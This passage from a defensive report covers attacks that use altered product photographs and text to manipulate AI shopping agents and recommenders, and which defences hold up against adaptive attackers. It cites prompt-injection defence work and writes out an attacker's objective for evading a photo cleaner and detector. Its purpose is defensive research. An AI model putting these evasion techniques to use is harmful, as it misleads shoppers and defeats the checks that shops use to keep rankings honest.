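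Experiments can also understate the danger by averaging results over randomly chosen targets, because an attacker needs only one target that works well. A real attacker can choose a question that hardly anyone else has answered, as Burke did, or try ten products and continue with the one where the attack works best.

Feedback from real buyers can increase or reduce an attack's effect. A single measurement soon after the attack tends to understate the gain for a kettle that shoppers like, and may overstate it for one they ignore or return. Buyer feedback could not correct the recommendation of Morrowen, because nobody could buy the deodorant and review it.

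These errors don't simply cancel out, so laboratory results can't all be reduced by the same factor. An experiment on a simplified shop is better for comparing two attacks, or the same attack with and without a defence, than for predicting how many extra kettles a seller would sell. Even a comparison can be wrong if the experiment leaves out something that affects one attack more than the other. For example, image processing affects pixel patterns more than captions.

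### What the platforms forbid

Google's spam policies define spam in Search as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into featuring content prominently". The definition explicitly includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search. PPC Land (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and reports that it added no new rules. An earlier version referred to content designed "to rank highly", which fits a list of links better than an AI-written answer, where a source may have no rank.

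Google finds violations of its spam policies through automated systems and, where needed, human review, and it may rank offending sites lower. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* says Google can also act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into AI-generated answers. The policies cover images as well as web pages, so a photograph perturbed to raise a product in Google's results would appear to break them.

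The rules apply only to Google Search, and they don't seem to cover a button that writes to the memory of another company's assistant. A website could lose its Google ranking for deceptive content while ChatGPT continued to recommend it.

Shops submit products to Google Shopping through Google's Merchant Center. According to Dataiads, Merchant Center requires a real product with a price, stock and an identifiable seller, so Morrowen could not have appeared there. ChatGPT could recommend Morrowen because its web search accepted a page with nothing for sale. Dataiads has an interest in persuading shops that product feeds matter, but its distinction between product listings and web pages is sound. Checking that a product is real would still not stop someone from listing a real kettle with an altered photograph.

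## Which defences hold up when the attacker knows about them?

Many defences against altered photographs work well on the attacks that existed when engineers built them, but fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Adaptive attacks are the most important test for a shop, because a seller with money at stake can study a defence and try again.

### What counts as a fair test

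A shop might slightly blur every photograph before its encoder processes it. This stops a pattern built without accounting for the blur, because the pattern loses its fine detail. But a seller who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation, so that projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a pattern that works after blurring.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out rules for testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it. The designers first specify the defence completely. The attacker may then use any knowledge of it, within agreed limits on what an attacker can know and change. If the designers later modify the defence, they have to test it again by attacking the new version.

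The paper also recommends trying several attacks and counting the best result for each image. Suppose one attack works on half of a shop's photographs and a second attack works on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but a seller who tries both succeeds on every photograph.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as only a sanity check. It also warns that an adaptive attack is probably badly designed if it does no better than an ordinary one. One attack it reviewed averaged several finished perturbations, each from a method that didn't work against the defence. Averaging the gradients at every step would have been a stronger test.

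Few defences have held up against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and design their attack to get around it. Zhang and colleagues, who disguised a $50 watch as a Rolex, list ten detection methods that adaptive attackers evaded, seven defences from one 2018 conference that failed, and another thirteen, published between 2018 and 2020, that researchers broke. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic studies of defences against planted instructions still use attacks that don't adapt. Of the defences for marketing systems, researchers tested the correction for hubs in music recommendation against adaptive attacks, but not the scanner for planted hubs or the detectors for manipulated listings.

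### Twenty attempts

Even a defence that passes will let some attacks through. If it blocks 95% of attempts and a seller tries 20 independent variants, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A defence that blocked 99% would reduce this to 18%, but 69 attempts would bring it back to 50%.

Whether retrying helps depends on what the 95% means. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a seller can improve their odds by trying more photographs. If instead 5% of products are easy to promote and the rest are impossible, a seller with one kettle has a 5% chance however many photographs they try. Real cases probably fall in between, because a defence that stops one altered photograph of a kettle is likely to stop a similar one.

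Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would test variants in private first. This works well against a shopping agent built on a commercial model, but less well against a shop's own ranker, because the attacker has to upload each variant to test it and the shop can record the uploads. If the shop closes the attacker's seller account after one blocked attempt, the attacker needs a new account to try again.

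### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to fix the model itself by including attacked inputs in its training. Deldjoo and colleagues describe it as a min-max problem. With θ for the model's parameters, one common form is

minimise over θ: ℓ(θ, x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ)

The inner part finds the change δ that causes the largest error ℓ, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that error. The weight λ sets how much attacked inputs count relative to ordinary ones.

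In the earlier studio texture example, adversarial training would push the model towards using only the size of the product. This protection would reduce the model's accuracy on unmanipulated photographs by almost 15 points.

The inner search also takes time. With ten steps of PGD, each update requires about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

In recommenders, user and item IDs can't change slightly, so researchers perturbed the model's parameters instead, as *Robust Recommender System* (2023) explains. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), introduced in 2018, does this to the embeddings of users and items. It starts from the usual training error for a user u, a chosen item i and an unchosen item j:

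L = −ln σ( s(u, i) − s(u, j) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes adversarial personalized ranking (APR), which finds the change to the embeddings, within a limit ρ, that raises the error most, then adds the error after that change to the original error. Suppose the user's embedding is (1, 0), the chosen item's is (0.8, 0) and the unchosen item's is (0.6, 0). The chosen item leads by 0.2 and the error is 0.60. If the attacker can move each item's embedding by 0.1, both can be moved to (0.7, 0), which removes the lead and raises the error to 0.69. Training then adjusts the embeddings to widen the gap between the two items.

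APR needs one extra gradient per update, which roughly doubles the computation for that part of training. It can also improve accuracy on ordinary data, according to *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020). But the original evidence for APR's robustness came from single-step perturbations, and the same paper notes that multi-step attacks on image classifiers have been over 60% more effective than single-step ones.

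APR's budget also doesn't match anything a seller can do. Nobody outside the shop can edit an embedding directly. Fake accounts can shift one at the next retraining, but a shop that knows its model tolerates a shift of 0.1 still doesn't know how many fake accounts the model can withstand.

AMR applies the same idea to the features that an encoder extracts from a photograph. In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AMR against changes to the pixels. They gave VBPR five extra rounds of adversarial training. Each user's list contained one item the user had chosen and 100 random items. On Amazon fashion products, the chosen item ranked in the top ten for 46.8% of users, with or without AMR.

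Attacking the photographs with the fast gradient sign method reduced this to 1.2% for ordinary VBPR and 1.1% for AMR. With PGD, both fell to zero. AMR therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but it gave no protection either. It probably failed because small pixel changes grow as they pass through the encoder and move its output much further than AMR's training allowed for. The test was also short, at five rounds, and was run by researchers with a rival defence.

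*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training that perturbs a text ranker's word embeddings. The training reduced the success rate of PRADA, an attack that replaces important words, from 78.6% to 38.1%. But the success rate of another attack, which adds natural-looking text that the ranker wrongly scores as relevant, rose from 51.2% to 75.6%. Ranking also got worse on ordinary searches. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the first relevant result always comes top, fell from 87.1 to 82.6.

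Adversarial training for images holds up better against adaptive attacks than most defences, but Zhang and colleagues note that it scales poorly to large models and that protection against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to another. A model trained to resist pixel noise may still misclassify an object with an adversarial sticker on it. On loan records, adversarial training protected two of five networks well but ruined two others.

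### Guarantees for a limited change

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the result. Even an attacker who knows about the defence would have to exceed that budget to succeed.

The lead-scoring example gives a simple certificate. A junior employee who has visited the pricing page twice would score below the threshold even after claiming to be a director, so no false job title can get this lead a call. The certificate does not cover extra visits.

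Certifying a text ranker is harder because there are too many possible rewrites to check. RobustMask hides most of the words at random, scores the listing, repeats this many times and averages the scores. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of the masked copies will hide all of those words, so their scores will stay the same.

Suppose a listing has T words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes R. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k words from n, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

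Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the average can't rise by more than Δ. If the tenth result leads the eleventh by more than Δ, no change of R words can push the eleventh into the top ten.

When six words of a 60-word text are showing, Δ is 0.10 for one changed word, 0.28 for three and 0.90 for 18. A guarantee against changes to 18 words, or 30% of the text, would therefore need neighbouring results to have scores 0.90 apart, which must be rare.

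Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim to certify more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes of up to 30%. Their printed formula has an extra factor of 1/C(T, k), which appears to be a mistake. Suppose a two-word listing is scored as two copies, each showing one word. If changing one word raises its copy's score from 0 to 1, the average rises by 0.5, but the printed formula allows a rise of at most 0.25. With 60 words and six showing, the extra factor is about one in 50 million, so almost any lead would count as safe under the formula. They also estimate the attacked text's average score, although an attacker can choose words that raise it. The certified shares are best treated as unproven until somebody recalculates them.

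The masking may still work as an ordinary defence. The researchers tried four attacks on a ranker built on the language model BERT, changing no more than 5% of each passage. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in the top-ten test.

| Attack | No masking | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query inserted at the start | 92.9% | 33.3% | 11.9% |
| Natural-looking text added | 51.2% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
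| Trigger phrase added | 29.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| Important words replaced | 78.6% | 33.3% | 23.8% |

The original table labels these figures defence success rates, but the discussion treats them as attack success rates. With 60% of words masked, mean reciprocal rank on ordinary searches fell from 85.7 to 83.6 on the same dataset. An older certified method, which requires the attacker's list of synonyms, reduced it to 77.4.

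Masking 90% of the words stopped every attack on a second ranker, BGE. But the researchers don't report how well BGE ranked honest passages with that much masking, and a ranker that barely responds to the text would also be hard to manipulate. And they don't say whether they rebuilt the attacks to target the masked ranker, so these may not be adaptive tests.

The method also makes ranking require much more computation. The researchers averaged scores over 50 to 200 masked copies, so reordering 1,000 candidates with 50 copies each means computing 50,000 scores per search. They consider the overhead low because the ranker is small, but they limited one comparison to the smaller of their two datasets because running it on the larger one would have taken too long.

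For a shop, the main weakness is the assumed limit on how much an attacker can change. A seller who rewrites a whole description changes far more than 5% of it, and a new listing has no earlier version to measure changes against.

Records made up of categories need a different proof. A factorization machine, a common type of click-rate model, gives each field value a weight and each pair of values an interaction:

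score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the record has value i and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over pairs of values. If a record has ten fields with 20 possible values each, there are 16,245 ways to change exactly two fields, so a computer could check them all. There are about 624 million ways to change five, so a proof has to bound the largest possible change in score without trying every record. *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. Such a proof could cover false entries on a form if the company knows how many fields a person can falsify.

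Photographs are the hardest inputs to defend. According to Zhang and colleagues, certificates based on random noise require a lot of computation and usually cover only changes so small that an attacker can make larger ones without people noticing.

### Cleaning and checking photographs

A shop can leave the recommender unchanged and try to remove the attack from the photograph first. Yin and colleagues trained a network on pairs of clean and attacked images to recover the clean image from the attacked one. The network learns to match both the clean image's pixels and the features that a standard image encoder extracts from them. When using the network, the shop can also shrink the cleaned photograph by a small random amount and pad the edges to restore its size.

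A second network compares the photograph with its cleaned version, and the system flags the photograph as attacked if their embeddings are far apart.

The table shows how often the item each user actually chose ranked in the top ten. All results use the same Amazon fashion data and the same lists of 101 items.

| Photographs | No defence | Cleaning | Cleaning and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
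| Unaltered | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.2% | 44.1% | 43.3% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 5.6% | 26.5% |

Cleaning almost completely undid the one-step attack, but PGD still did serious damage. The paper also gives results for a second recommender, DVBPR. Apart from rounding, almost all of them are about 1.112 times the corresponding VBPR figures, on both datasets and under every attack. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the DVBPR figures don't count as independent confirmation, and they are a reason to treat the other results with caution.

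The framework also appeared to stop attacks that promote a chosen item. Against Liu and Larson's insider attack with a budget of 32/255, it cut the average score gain from 7.13 to 0.32. But the average score is a poor measure of promotion, since the same attack once lowered an item's average score while putting it into many more users' top five.

These tests also don't show what happens when the attacker knows about the cleaning. The researchers computed the attacks on the recommender alone, and they trained the cleaner on the same two methods they used to test it. An attacker with full knowledge could include both networks in the search:

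minimise ℓ(F(T(x + δ)), y*) + c · max(0, d(x + δ) − 0.2), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here F is the recommender, T is the cleaner, d is the detector's distance and 0.2 is its threshold. The first part favours a photograph that still works after cleaning, and the second penalises one that the detector would flag, with c setting the size of the penalty. The attacker can handle the random resizing by averaging over several random sizes. A seller without access to the cleaner would have to train a similar one and hope that the attack transfers.

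The detector was right for 88% to 97% of test photographs, depending on the data and the size of the perturbation. Half of the photographs had been attacked. On Amazon fashion with a perturbation budget of 16/255, it was wrong 3.4% of the time. If its error rate were the same on unaltered photographs, it would wrongly flag about 270,000 of the 8 million products in a catalogue like Target's.

General-purpose models may be able to help with detection. Zhang and colleagues showed three commercial models a photograph of a person beside an altered version, and the models described two different people. When asked which picture had been manipulated, all three chose correctly because of visible noise. A shop's task is much harder, because it doesn't have the original for comparison or know in advance that a picture has been altered.

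### Waiting for evidence from shoppers

The remaining measures leave the encoder unchanged and limit what a seller gains by fooling it. Most are proposals, supported more by reasoning about how the attacks work than by tests.

A shop could give less weight to photographs and text until shoppers' behaviour confirms them. Evidence-first ranking takes a similar approach with new videos, and test results support it. But when a product such as a kettle is new, the shop has no shopper behaviour to use and must rely on the seller's listing.

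The shop could instead show every new kettle to a fixed number of shoppers and rank it by what they do. An altered photograph would not raise a kettle's ranking during the trial. But small trials can underrate good products. If 2% of shoppers who see a kettle buy it, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 50 will. With 200 showings, the chance falls to about 2%, but the shop must give four times as much space to untested products.

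A trial also makes fake customer activity more valuable, so the shop should give completed purchases more weight than clicks. A seller can fake purchases too, but each one costs them fees and delivery. But with this weighting, an honest new seller without friends to place early orders could lose to a dishonest one who pays for them.

### Comparing the photograph with the text and price

The models mistook the disguised watch for a Rolex, but its price was $50. A program that compared the apparent brand with the price could flag the listing or tell the agent to ignore the photograph. The best evidence for this approach is Qian and Kang's price check, which sharply reduced their attack's success but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

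Tests on news articles also suggest that readable text can weaken an attack on a picture. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of an article, the attack failed on every model they tested, probably because the models could read the text. When they perturbed the whole screenshot, including the words, five of six models named Elon Musk every time, although the article's title named a South Korean actor. A shop should therefore take the title and price from its database, where an altered picture can't affect them.

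Checking the photograph against other pictures is less reliable. An altered photograph of Donald Trump made Google's reverse image search return results about Musk, so an agent that misidentified the picture and used this search to verify it could get the same wrong answer from the search.

Comparing a product's photograph with its title also fails when the attack makes them match. If a kettle seller alters a photograph so that the model places it closer to searches for kettles, it also becomes a better match for the word "kettle". In image search, planted hubs were closer to captions, on average, than the genuine photographs those captions described. The check works better when a photograph is altered to resemble a different kind of product than when it is altered to match its own kind more strongly.

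Honest sellers of unusual goods would have the most trouble with this defence. A handmade kettle shaped like a pumpkin might match its title poorly, and a new seller with one dark photograph would look more suspicious than an established brand with ten good ones.

### Limits on edits and queries

Limits reduce the number of attempts in the retry calculation. Suppose a defence blocks 95% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and a shop allows three new photographs a month. The seller's chance of at least one success is 14% in the first month, but it rises to 84% over a year, after 36 attempts. The limit gives the shop time to notice the attempts, though it doesn't stop a transfer attack.

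A shop can also look for a series of suspicious queries. The defence Blacklight does this by comparing each query with earlier ones, but *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) reports that adaptive versions of existing attacks got past it. An attacker can also spread queries across several accounts, so simple limits per account work best where opening an account is difficult.

Liu and Larson propose locking a product's photograph after the first interactions with the product. This would hurt inexperienced sellers most, because they are more likely to discover that their first picture was bad. A shop could instead let sellers replace the photograph but send the product back to a short trial, which would remove the benefit of swapping photographs without forcing anyone to keep a poor one.

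### Proof of where a photograph came from

A camera could sign each picture with a secret key, so that changing a single pixel would invalidate the signature. Newer cryptographic methods aim to allow approved edits, such as cropping, and still prove that the picture came from that camera. Zhang and colleagues mention such checks as a hypothetical solution.

They would stop a seller from adding a pixel pattern after taking the photograph, but not from placing popular jeans beside a pair of shoes, because the jeans would be in the original photograph. A seller could also try photographing a printed or on-screen copy of an altered picture, although the pattern might not survive.

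Many pictures from honest sellers would also fail the check, because sellers replace backgrounds, correct colours, use manufacturers' pictures and show computer-generated images of products that aren't in stock yet. If a shop ranked unsigned pictures lower, it would favour sellers whose equipment can sign pictures over small sellers with old phones.

### Reviewing sudden rises

A shop could ask staff to examine products that rise quickly in the rankings. In a catalogue of 8 million, a rule that flagged one product in a thousand each week would give them 8,000 to check. At two minutes each, the checks would take 267 hours a week, the work of nearly seven full-time staff.

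Reviewers would easily spot a kettle that appeared in searches for gift bags, but one that appeared in searches for kettles would look normal, and they couldn't see a faint pixel pattern in its photograph. They could learn more by replacing the seller's photograph with a new one of the same kettle and running the ranking again. If the kettle fell from third place to three-hundredth, they would need to find out why, since the seller might simply have taken a better photograph.

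New products are again the difficult case because they have no earlier rank, so the shop can't tell a sudden rise from a good start. Flagging every new product with a high rank would catch some attacks, but it would also delay the most promising legitimate ones. The shop could instead leave flagged products on sale at their current rank while staff check them, and accept that some with altered photographs will sell for a few days before they are caught.
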